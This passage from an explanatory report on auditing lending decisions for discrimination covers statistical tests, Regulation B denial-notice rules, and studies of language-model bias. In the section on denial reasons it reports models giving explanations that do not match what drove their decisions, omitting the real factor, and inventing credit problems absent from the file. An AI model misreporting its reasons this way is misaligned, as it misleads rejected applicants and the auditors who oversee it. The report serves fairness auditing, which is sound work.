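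The reply is persuasive that a risk exists, but not about how large it is. The name test is closer to ordinary use, and its approval gap was less than a sixth as large. The test with Freddie Mac borrowers is also reassuring in one respect, because the model showed no clear sign of inferring the borrower's race and charging more for it when the prompt contained only financial details and a state.

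A real loan file usually contains the applicant's name and address, though, and a mortgage file may also state the applicant's race, since mortgage lenders have to ask for it. Robinson's lender could accidentally give the model this information by uploading her complete application form.

The lender should therefore run the paired test on files exactly as the model receives them, changing every sign of the applicant's group. It should also run a separate version that states the applicant's race. If a gap appears only when the prompt states race, the lender can check that the model is never given a statement of race in actual use.

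## Comparing real decisions across groups

Real applicants differ in income, debts and credit history as well as group, so an outcome audit has to separate those differences from the way the lender treats each group. Suppose a lender approved 600 of 1,000 applications from group A and 168 of 400 from group B. The approval rates are 60% and 42%, a gap of 18 percentage points.

### The adverse impact ratio

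Auditors usually start by dividing one approval rate by the other:

adverse impact ratio = group B's approval rate / group A's approval rate = 42 / 60 = 0.70

The four-fifths benchmark, from the 1978 federal hiring guidelines, compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. This lender would have had to approve 192 group B applicants to reach 0.80, 24 more than it did.

The benchmark is as easy to pass with real decisions as with paired tests. Bhutta and colleagues, three Federal Reserve economists, found that lenders denied about 18% of Black mortgage applicants and 8% of white ones in 2018 and 2019. The ratio of Black to white approval rates was therefore 0.89, which passes the benchmark.

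### What the mix of applicants explains

Splitting the example's applicants into two credit-score bands changes the picture:

| Approvals | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 480 of 600 (80%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |
| Low scores | 120 of 400 (30%) | 72 of 280 (25.7%) |
| All applicants | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 168 of 400 (42%) |

The lender approved high-scoring applicants at the same rate in both groups. But 70% of group B's applicants had low scores, compared with 40% of group A's. To measure how much this matters, the auditor can calculate what group B's approval rate would have been if the lender had approved its applicants at group A's rate in each band:

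0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%

The mix of applicants therefore explains 60 − 45 = 15 points of the gap. The other 3 points, or 12 applicants, come from group B's lower approval rate in the low band. An auditor could instead apply group B's rates to group A's mix, which would leave 1.7 points unexplained. Applying group A's rates to group B's mix suits an audit better because it counts how many more of group B's own applicants would have been approved at group A's rates.

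The 18-point gap is far too large to be chance, but the 4.3-point difference in approval rates that remains in the low band could be, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to 11.1. The auditor can't tell from these records whether the lender treated low-scoring applicants differently by group. A paired test on the 680 low-band files would be a good next step.

Two bands are also very coarse. If group B's low scores cluster around 580 and group A's around 640, the lender could have applied one standard to everybody and still produced the 4.3-point gap. Auditors therefore usually control for several risk factors at once with a regression:

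denied = β × GroupB + f(credit score, debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio) + u

Here "denied" is 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval, GroupB is 1 for applicants from group B, f is the combined effect of the risk factors, and u is whatever the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β is the gap that remains after controlling for credit risk.

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, 2024) reports regressions of this kind on 4.1 million applications for standard home-purchase loans. Without controls, the denial rate was 8.4 points higher for Black applicants than for white ones. The gap fell to 3.2 points among applicants in the same narrow band of credit score and both ratios, and to 2.7 points when those applicants were also compared within the same lender. That is still large relative to the white denial rate of 5.3%.

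### Risk factors the auditor can't see

The remaining gap can come from something the lender considered and the auditor didn't, a problem known as omitted-variable bias. HMDA data, for example, do not record an applicant's cash reserves. If Black applicants have smaller reserves on average and lenders consider reserves, β will include the effect of reserves as well as any effect of race.

The auditor can calculate how important a missing factor would have to be to explain the gap. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev found that a factor as closely tied to both race and denial as credit score is could not account for the whole Black-white gap in denials, but one twice as strong could. Few single items in a loan file are likely to matter that much once the auditor has controlled for credit score, though several weaker ones together might.

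Bhutta and colleagues had better evidence on the missing factors, because their records included the recommendation of an automated underwriting system such as Desktop Underwriter. These systems consider reserves and other details that HMDA data omit, and they may not use race or neighbourhood. The researchers analysed nearly 9 million applications for 30-year fixed-rate loans from 2018 and 2019:

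| Applicants compared | Black-white denial gap (points) | Hispanic-white denial gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 3.1 |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Also similar in credit score, both ratios, income, loan size, county and lender | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s, which used detailed financial records, found a remaining gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the improvement since then to better compliance with fair lending law.

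They also argue that even the remaining 2-point gap overstates disparate treatment. The automated systems were 1.5 points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for white applicants who looked the same in the HMDA data. Since the software didn't use race, the applications must have differed in some way that the data don't show. A lender with tougher rules than the software on, say, reserves would then deny more Black applicants without considering race.

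To test this, the researchers measured the strictness of each of the 100 largest lenders by how often it denied white applicants, after accounting for their finances. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained Black-white gaps (a correlation of 0.63), and the most lenient had almost none. Among lenders whose loans the researchers could track, the stricter ones also had fewer borrowers fall behind, which suggests that their rules screened out risk.

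This argument is good but not decisive, because a lender that turns down more people also gives its staff more opportunities to treat applicants unequally, which could produce the same correlation. It is weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the software treated them almost the same as white applicants with similar finances. Lenders often attributed these unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. The researchers found signs that lenders gave minority borrowers poorer service, and less help with paperwork could lead to incomplete files.

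Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, found that the unexplained Black-white gap in approvals was 2.4 points at the start of the month and zero by the end. Applications arrive evenly through the month, but lenders complete about half of their loans in the last week. Differences in hidden risks such as reserves wouldn't normally disappear within four weeks, so the pattern suggests that hidden risk doesn't fully explain the gap and that staff discretion matters, unless lenders tend to leave stronger Black applicants' files until later in the month.

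Auditors can use these mortgage studies as a benchmark. If a lender that uses a language model has an unexplained Black-white gap of 5 points with the same controls, it is doing worse than the market did in 2018 and 2019. A gap of 2 points would be ordinary but could still be unlawful. Automation alone doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. The software's recommendations differed by about 9 points between Black and white applicants, as much as lenders' final decisions did, and unexplained gaps were no smaller at online lenders, which automate more of the process.

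### Controls that hide a disparity

Adding controls doesn't always make an auditor's estimate more accurate. In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) estimated the Black-white denial gap using different controls and statistical models. The largest estimate was more than six times the smallest.

The property's county was one of the controls that shrank the gap. Location can be a proxy for race, so controlling for it may remove the disparity the audit is meant to find. Redlining, the practice of refusing loans in minority neighbourhoods, is the classic case. If a lender denies everyone in a mostly Black neighbourhood, Black and white applicants there are denied at the same rate. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that an audit that controlled for neighbourhood would then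 find no discrimination. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev left geography out of their regressions partly for this reason.

The right controls depend on the legal question. Elzayn and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ian Ayres, who argues that a test for disparate treatment should control for anything that plausibly influenced the decision, while a test for disparate impact should control only for factors the lender has a business reason to use. An auditor might control for the default rate at the applicant's college when testing for disparate treatment, but leave it out when testing for disparate impact unless the lender can justify using it.

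Controlling for a language model's output can also hide bias. Suppose a model reads bank statements and grades each applicant's income stability from 1 to 5, and it tends to give group B a 3 where it would give group A a 4. If the lender approves applicants strictly by grade, applicants with the same grade have the same chance of approval, so an auditor who controls for the grade will find no gap even though the grade itself is biased. Controls such as verified income and debts should come from the original documents. Even the income figure in the lender's database is unsafe to use as a control if a language model extracted it.

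### Equal error rates and calibration

Instead of listing risk factors, an auditor can compare decisions with what borrowers later did. Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, require the lender to approve the same share of each group's good borrowers and the same share of each group's bad ones:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

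P(x | y) means the probability of x among applicants for whom y is true. Calibration, by contrast, concerns the meaning of a risk score. If the score s is a predicted probability of repayment, then among applicants with that score, the share who repay should be s in both groups:

P(repays | score s, A) = P(repays | score s, B) = s

If scores are calibrated, nine in ten applicants with a score of 90% repay, whichever group they belong to. For a lender that only approves or denies, the nearest equivalent is that approved applicants from both groups repay at the same rate.

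Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 applicants in group A would repay, and 600 of every 1,000 in group B. The lender approves 90% of those who would repay and 30% of the rest, so its error rates are equal:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved and repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved and default | 60 | 120 |
| Approval rate | 78% | 66% |
| Repayment among the approved | 92.3% | 81.8% |

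The error rates are equal, but the approval rates differ by 12 points and the repayment rates by 10.5 points. The adverse impact ratio is 0.85, so the lender would pass the four-fifths benchmark.

### Why the criteria conflict

The gap in repayment follows from a short formula. The odds of repayment among approved applicants equal the odds among all applicants, multiplied by how much likelier the lender is to approve a good borrower than a bad one:

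repay / default among the approved = (repay / default among all) × (90% / 30%)

For group A this is (800 / 200) × 3 = 12, or 12 repayments for every default. For group B it is (600 / 400) × 3 = 4.5. Equal error rates make the last factor the same for both groups, so approved applicants can repay at equal rates only if the groups had equal repayment odds to begin with. The exception is a lender that never approves anyone who would default.

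The lender could raise the repayment rate among group B's approved borrowers to 92.3%, the same as group A's, by still approving 540 of the good borrowers but only 45 of the 400 bad ones. It would then approve about 11% of group B's bad borrowers and 30% of group A's, so error rates would no longer be equal. Group B's approval rate would fall to 58.5%, and the adverse impact ratio would drop to 0.75, below the benchmark.

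Requiring equal approval rates causes a different problem. To approve 78% of group B, the lender would need 780 approvals, but only 600 applicants would repay. At least 180 of the approved borrowers would therefore default, and at most 76.9% would repay. Elzayn and colleagues cite two proofs from 2017 that such conflicts arise whenever groups differ in their underlying rates and prediction is imperfect. A better model can reduce the conflict, but an auditor can't expect a lender to satisfy every criterion.

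Real credit scores show the same conflict. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census data on race. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years. By the calibration criterion, the score was too high for Black people. But among people with the same later repayment record, Black people had lower scores than white people, so the score was too low for them by a criterion related to equal error rates.

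The score's developer reported no racial bias in its calibration. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced it mainly to the use of ZIP codes to estimate race. An auditor who has to infer applicants' groups could therefore easily miss a calibration problem.

Selective labels make error rates hard to measure. Elzayn and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using an algorithm to find people who had sent nearly identical mortgage applications to more than one lender and eventually got a loan. Among those who went on to repay, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had every application approved. Among those who defaulted, the difference was small. The method provides little information about people whom every lender rejected, who may have suffered most from any discrimination.

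Calibration is easier to check, but a lender can satisfy it and still discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) uses a form of redlining to show this. Suppose 15% of Black residents and 15% of white residents in a neighbourhood would default, and a lender assigns all of them a 15% default risk, ignoring their incomes and debts. The score is calibrated, yet a Black applicant there with excellent finances receives the same poor score as everyone else. An audit that tests calibration must also check that the lender used the relevant financial information.

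Coarse scores can also make default rates differ between groups. If a language model labels applicants only "low risk" or "high risk", group B's low-risk applicants may default more often than group A's just because a larger share of them are near the boundary. The same problem affects any audit that compares average default rates.

### Why average default rates mislead

Becker argued that a group held to a stricter standard should default less often. His argument applies to marginal applicants, those the lender only just approved. Comparing groups' average default rates among all approved applicants can give the wrong answer, a problem known as infra-marginality.

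Suppose a lender knows every applicant's default risk exactly. Group A has 800 applicants with a 2% risk and 200 with a 9% risk. Group B has 400 with a 2% risk, 400 with a 6% risk and 200 with a 9% risk. If the lender approves everyone with a risk below 10%, it treats the groups equally, but 3.4% of group A's borrowers default and 5.0% of group B's. The averages wrongly suggest that the lender favoured group B.

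Suppose the lender discriminates by approving group B applicants only if their risk is below 7%. It turns down the 200 riskiest, and group B's default rate falls to 4.0%. That is still higher than group A's 3.4%, so comparing average default rates would suggest that the lender favours group B. Comparing the riskiest applicants it approved reveals the discrimination, because it accepted a 9% risk from group A and no more than 6% from group B.

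Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, analyzed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this problem can produce misleading results in practice. Their alternative test jointly estimates the distribution of risk in each group and the threshold applied to it. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, offer a simpler approach. They proved that, under a condition on how risk is distributed in the two groups, a comparison of approval rates and a comparison of repayment rates can't both be wrong. If the lender approves group B less often and group B's borrowers repay more often, the auditor can then conclude that the lender discriminated against group B. The condition holds approximately in the lending data they examined.

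In US mortgages, the two comparisons conflict. Lenders deny Black applicants more often, but Elzayn and colleagues found that, among loans made from 2004 to 2021, 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within two years. The combined test is therefore inconclusive.

Elzayn and colleagues then looked for marginal applicants directly, reasoning that someone who sends nearly the same application to two lenders and receives one approval and one denial must be close to the borderline. Marginal Black applicants defaulted more often than marginal white ones, which is the opposite of what a stricter standard for Black applicants would produce. This doesn't show that lenders deliberately favoured Black applicants, because a default model that leaves out race can underestimate their risk, and lenders may care about profit as well as default.

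When a lender uses a numerical score, the auditor can compare repayment between groups just above the approval cutoff. A language model that suggests only "approve", "refer" or "deny" has no such cutoff. The auditor can reasonably look instead at applicants whom the model referred for closer review and underwriters then approved, though any repayment gap between groups could come from the underwriters as well as the model.

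Small lenders will struggle with any of these tests. If Black applicants submit 13% of the 3,000 personal loan applications that Keisha Robinson's lender receives each year, and the lender approves 60% of those, it makes 234 loans to Black borrowers. If 8% of these borrowers default, that is about 19 people, and the margin of error on the default rate is about 3.5 percentage points. Restricting the comparison to marginal borrowers would leave only a handful of defaults.

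### A profit test at an online lender

Profit can be more informative than default rates when a lender charges riskier borrowers more. If the lender prices risk accurately, the extra interest should make up for the extra defaults, so loans to every group should earn similar expected returns even if the groups differ in risk. Comparing returns therefore reduces the problem of infra-marginality. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably overcharged that group for its risk.

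In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (December 2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues applied this test to a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically. The platform used a conventional machine-learning model, not a language model. The researchers had payment records for 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019 and all the information the model used to predict risk. They estimated borrowers' race from names and addresses, and their sex from first names.

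For each group, they calculated the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which the payments received are worth exactly the amount lent. A lender that lends $1,000 and receives $1,083 a year later earns 8.3%.

| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

The platform therefore gave Black borrowers and men relatively favourable prices for their risk, and women relatively unfavourable ones. Coots and colleagues tested three explanations for the gaps.

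Loans to Black borrowers and men earned lower returns, even though these borrowers were among the riskiest groups and the platform had set higher target returns for them. A cautious lender may demand higher returns on riskier loans, so caution should have made these loans more profitable.

Another possibility was that Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. The researchers used a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they originally requested. The gaps between groups remained similar, so shopping around probably doesn't explain them.

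The best-supported explanation was poor calibration. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same information, without race or sex. This model underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. The platform's actual interest rates fit the same pattern, since at any given rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

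Adding estimated race and sex to the substitute model corrected its calibration but raised its overall accuracy only from 0.665 to 0.667, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the miscalibration. The correction would have cut approvals by 3 points for Black applicants and raised them by 1.5 points for women, while adding 0.8 percentage points to Black borrowers' average interest rate. The platform couldn't lawfully adopt the correction, because using race or sex this way would be disparate treatment.

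The result for Black borrowers agrees with the credit-score evidence from Bakker and colleagues, but its size is uncertain because borrowers were still repaying these loans when the pandemic began in 2020. If the pandemic hurt Black borrowers' finances more than others', their loans would have earned less even with accurate pricing by the platform in 2019.

The test also covers only pricing, not approvals. As Coots and colleagues point out, a lender could reject minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans fairly and still pass. An auditor should therefore combine the test with a comparison of approval rates that controls for credit risk. The test is still useful for a lender that rents a closed language model, because it requires only payment records and borrowers' groups, not access to the model. The main drawback is the delay, since a three-year loan made today won't have a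 complete payment record until late 2029.

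## Checking the reasons given for a denial

Repayment records don't cover the applicants a lender turned down, but those applicants do receive reasons for the denial, which an auditor can compare between groups as soon as the letters go out. Applicants use these reasons to decide what to fix or dispute. For example, Keisha Robinson may pay off her car loan before applying again if her letter lists her debts as the reason, but she can't tell what to change if the only reason listed is "other".

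### What Regulation B requires

A US lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A denial notice must either give the reasons or explain how to request them. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The rule sets no number of reasons, but according to the official commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help.

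The commentary also requires reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If a scoring system produced the denial, the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A lender also may not give "incomplete application" as the reason if it had enough information to decide. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* shows that the July 2026 amendment left these requirements in place.

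Many lenders pick reasons from a sample checklist in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. If the real factor is not on the list, the lender must add it, or tick "other" and explain it, rather than just tick the closest item.

The commentary treats any scoring method without the required statistical validation as a "judgmental system". The reasons given for a denial under such a system must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. A general-purpose language model probably falls into this category, although the wording assumes a human decision-maker. A cautious lender would hold the model's reasons to the same standard of accuracy as an underwriter's.

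Federal guidance on this subject is no longer in effect. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered denial notices for decisions that rely on complex algorithms. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) considered whether lenders that use AI may rely on the sample checklist even when its reasons are inaccurate. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to the notice quoted by Forvis Mazars (2025), the withdrawals are "not necessarily final", but the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

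The duty that the withdrawn circulars interpreted remains in the regulation, and the guidance on checklists is still in Appendix C. A lender therefore can't excuse an inaccurate reason because a language model wrote it.

### Why a generated reason may not be the real one

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by predicting plausible words, so the explanation may not match the computation behind the decision. A mismatch is more likely if a human underwriter made the decision and the model only drafts the letter, because the model then has to infer the underwriter's reasons.

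Small models from 2024 were often wrong about what affected their own predictions. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) asked four of them whether each of 12 numerical items in a loan application would raise, lower or not affect the predicted chance of repayment. It compared their answers with SHAP values, which estimate each item's effect on the predictions by substituting other values for it. The answers matched for about 3 to 8 of the 12 items, when guessing would match about 4. In a related experiment, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma-2-9B described a high debt-to-income ratio as bad for repayment, although high ratios appeared to raise the chance of repayment it predicted. This evidence is indirect, because the questions were about each item in general, not about why a model had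 rejected a particular applicant.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* is closer to a rejected applicant's situation. It reports tests of seven models from 2025 on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each in two versions that differed in one trait. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, its reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable when it rejected one version and as outweighed by good credit when it approved the other. Five of the seven models favoured women, by up to 2.8 percentage points, and usually did not cite sex. The citation rates are approximate because another language model judged what each response cited, and it agreed with human annotators on 84% of a sample.

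The debt-to-income example is difficult for auditors because the ratio was in the file and the model reported it correctly. An auditor who checked the rejection against the file would find no error. The problem appears only when the auditor compares the two versions.

### True but incomplete reasons

A reason can be accurate and still mislead the applicant. Suppose Robinson's lender ignores her overtime income, which puts her debt-to-income ratio at 45.5%, above the 43% limit. The lender also requires a credit score of at least 680 for loans above 85% of a home's value, like hers, and her score is 660. The denial letter mentions only her debts. She pays off her car loan, which lowers the ratio to 38.2%, and applies again. The lender then denies her because of her credit score.

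*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested whether 20 models' explanations of a denial gave enough reasons for the person to change the outcome. It used rules for computer access and US public benefits, not credit. When several reasons applied, the five leading commercial models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough of them in 92% to 99% of cases. Smaller models did much worse. Of the explanations in which Gemma-3-12B stated one true reason in full, 79% would have left the person denied. Checking whether the cited reasons were correct detected these failures no better than chance.

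Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a denial, but not to tell applicants how to get approved. Omitting the credit score from Robinson's letter could therefore break the rule as well as waste her money.

Incomplete reasons also make it harder to judge whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model behaved. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. A sufficiency test keeps only the cited information and checks whether the model reaches the same decision. Robinson's letter would pass, because her debts alone are enough for a denial. A comprehensiveness test removes the cited information and checks whether the decision changes. Her letter would fail, because the model would still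 deny her over her credit score. An auditor should run both tests on denial letters, since a lender must give real reasons and not omit a principal one.

### An audit of denial reasons

Agarwal and colleagues looked for differences in reasons as well as decisions. They started with conventional home-purchase applications that lenders in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas had denied in 2023, and used them to make 8,373 pairs of prompts. Of these pairs, 3,744 came from Hispanic neighbourhoods, 2,446 from Asian ones and 2,183 from Black ones. Each prompt listed the applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, and the type and purpose of the loan. It also gave the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income, the only figures that differed within a pair.

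The researchers ran four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, at temperature zero. A model had to approve or deny the application and, for a denial, choose from the nine standard HMDA denial codes. The results below are for the baseline prompt, without the anti-bias instructions that the researchers tried later. The last four columns count the combinations of state and racial group, out of 15, in which the version with the minority neighbourhood fared significantly worse:

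| Model | Average denial gap (points) | Denied more often | Given more reasons | Collateral cited more often | "Other" cited more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 2 | 12 | 11 | 11 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, 20.6 points for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. Mistral-7B would have passed most audits of its decisions. In the same New York comparison, it denied 20.9% of both versions, but it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic neighbourhoods and 2.56 for the white ones.

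To compare reasons, the researchers used only pairs in which the model had denied both versions. Collateral appeared as a reason in 39.7% of these denials by Llama-3.1-8B for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 25.4% for the matching white ones, although the loan-to-value ratio, the prompt's direct measure of collateral, was identical in both versions. For Mistral-7B, the reason was "other" in 51.3% of denials for the Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% for the white ones. This large difference comes from at most 78 applications, because Mistral-7B denied so few of the 373 in this group.

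Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% for the matching white ones, even though the prompt contained no credit history. The difference is 6.7 points, but the larger problem is that the model invented a credit problem in about half of these denials. An auditor who looked only for differences between groups would miss most of these cases.

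The models' reasons also matched the lenders' poorly. Agarwal and colleagues measured the match with Jaccard similarity, the number of codes that two lists share divided by the number of distinct codes across the two. If the lender cited only debt-to-income ratio and the model cited that plus collateral and credit history, the similarity would be 1/3. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. For three of the models, the match was usually worse when the prompt described the minority neighbourhood, even though that was the version the lender had seen. This suggests that the models made up the extra reasons instead of recovering the lender's, but the differences were tiny, averaging between 0.008 and 0.023.

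### How far the results apply

The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share, which a careful lender would never do because the commentary on Regulation B treats the race of a property's neighbours as a prohibited basis for a decision. An ordinary loan file would contain an address, which is a weaker signal, so the gaps could be much smaller in normal use.

The prompts also lacked credit scores, savings and employment history. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. The poor match with lenders is also less surprising, because the lenders had information that the models didn't. But the same information was missing from both versions of each application, so its absence alone can't explain why the reasons differed.

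The study has two further limits. The researchers put every prompt in one generic chat format instead of the format each model was trained on, which may have changed how the models followed instructions. They tested no larger or commercial models, which lenders are more likely to use. The study is therefore good evidence that equal denial rates can hide unequal reasons, but a poor guide to how often this happens with the models of late 2026.

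### Comparing reasons within pairs

An auditor can reuse the paired test of decisions. In the example with 1,000 applications, the lender's model denied both versions of 205. Suppose the auditor records the reasons for each denial, converts them to standard codes without looking at the names, and counts the pairs in which the two versions differ:

| Difference within the pair | Worse for the Black name | Worse for the white name | p-value |
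|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reasons | 52 | 28 | 0.007 |
| Collateral cited for one version only | 24 | 9 | 0.009 |
| "Other" cited for one version only | 19 | 4 | 0.002 |

The p-values come from McNemar's formula, which works here because the null hypothesis for each row is that the differences split evenly. If the auditor tests all nine codes, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.0056. The result for "other" meets that threshold but the result for collateral doesn't, so the auditor should repeat the collateral test on more files before drawing a conclusion.

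The same standard code can cover both specific and vague reasons. "Debt-to-income ratio" and "overall financial profile" might get the same code, but only the first gives Robinson something to check. The auditor should also mark whether each reason names a particular factor, again without seeing the applicant's name.

This comparison leaves out the 95 applications that the model denied in only one version. The applicants most directly harmed by the model's response to names are in this group, so the auditor should read the group's letters separately. If the model denied "Keisha Robinson" for insufficient income and approved the same file under another name, income can't be the whole explanation.

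### Checking each reason against the file

A reason fails if the model never received the information it refers to. Software can catch many of these cases by comparing the reason codes with the fields in the input. The auditor should then check the facts against the original documents. If the extraction step missed Robinson's overtime pay, "excessive obligations in relation to income" may accurately describe why the model denied her, but the income figure is wrong.

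To find out whether a reason drove the decision, the auditor can change the cited factor and run the model again. Suppose the model denies Robinson's application in 19 of 20 runs and gives her debt-to-income ratio as the principal reason. If lowering the ratio to 36% still produces 18 denials in 20 runs, but raising her credit score to 720 instead produces only 3, the model gave the wrong principal reason. The auditor should also change factors together, because when two factors are each enough for a denial, changing only one has no effect.

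Reading 100 letters from each group is a reasonable start. If the auditor finds no unsupported reasons in 100 letters, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

When a human underwriter makes the final decision, rerunning the model can't reveal the underwriter's reasons. The lender should have the underwriter record the principal reasons at the time of the decision and use the model only to put them into words. The auditor can then compare each letter with that record to find reasons that the model added, dropped or made vaguer, and check whether it did so more often for one group.

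## How an audit's design can create or hide a disparity

Three audits of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, reached different conclusions about its bias. Agarwal and colleagues found that it denied mortgages more often in minority neighbourhoods, while Tripathy and Buckmann found that it treated typically Black and white names equally. In hiring, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that it advanced candidates with Black names to a phone interview 3 percentage points more often than identical candidates with white names, the largest such gap among 14 models. The model was the same each time, so the results must differ because of how the researchers tested it.

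### The signal, the surrounding text and the task

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested whether different signals of race are interchangeable. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They signalled the user's race through a first name, African American dialect, a past conversation or a plain statement. When the signal was a name, Black and white users received almost the same answers on average. Dialect and plain statements often produced gaps, and in GPT-5.2's legal advice some signals favoured Black users while others favoured white users.

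The researchers also measured how far each signal moved the answer to each question. The shifts for Black and white users were nearly identical when the kind of signal was the same (a correlation of about 0.98), but the shifts for users of the same race were less similar when the kind of signal differed (about 0.66). The models were therefore responding largely to the wording that came with a signal. Finding no disparity with names is thus little evidence of how a model would treat an applicant whose letter is in dialect.

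The amount of financial detail in a prompt can reverse a racial gap. When Cook and Kazinnik gave the open model Command R only a credit score and a race, it quoted Black applicants interest rates 97 basis points lower than those for white applicants. With fuller financial details, its rates for Black applicants were 23 basis points higher. If a lender gives the model full files, an audit that used the short prompt would report the gap in the wrong direction.

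Results for approvals may not carry over to other tasks. *MortarBench* (2026) tested seven models on finding foreign transfers in mortgage applicants' bank statements. The models labelled as foreign 15.7% of transfers from people with English names and 74.0% of transfers from people with non-English names. A model could pass a test for name bias in approvals and still cause extra questions for applicants whose relatives have non-English names.

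### Rating applicants separately or ranking them together

Lukk (2026) proposed in *FairFund-Bench* that question format explains much of the conflict between audits. Lukk gave 14 models invented appeals for help with rent, medical costs or education. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, they scored Asian names 0.05 points above white names and Black names 0.09 points above white names. When they ranked several appeals together, they placed Asian names 0.067 positions behind white names and showed no clear difference between Black and white names.

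In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care). They took 12 profiles in each field from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) and paired each with 40 names. They tested three closed models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). Each model rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked profiles in sets of four. Including follow-up experiments, they made 40,726 requests.

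The main test, chosen before any data were collected, was whether the difference between Black and white names in hiring changed direction between ratings and rankings. That difference varied by only 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The researchers had also planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and of women with men, in every field and format. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

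This is good evidence against large effects of names in these models, but weaker evidence against Lukk's reversal. Lukk's ranking penalty was clearest for Asian names, whereas the main test concerned Black names. The lending comparison for Asian names also showed no reversal, but its interval, from −0.28 to 0.23 standard deviations, was too wide to rule one out. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's own appeals to their five models, both effects were in the direction Lukk had reported, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

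### A small advantage for Black names in ratings

The models rated loan applicants with Black names 0.045 points higher than the same applicants with white names (interval 0.016 to 0.074). In hiring the advantage was 0.047 points, and in triage it was almost zero. The lending interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, which narrowly misses the threshold of about 0.0014 that a result needed to survive the correction for 36 tests on its own.

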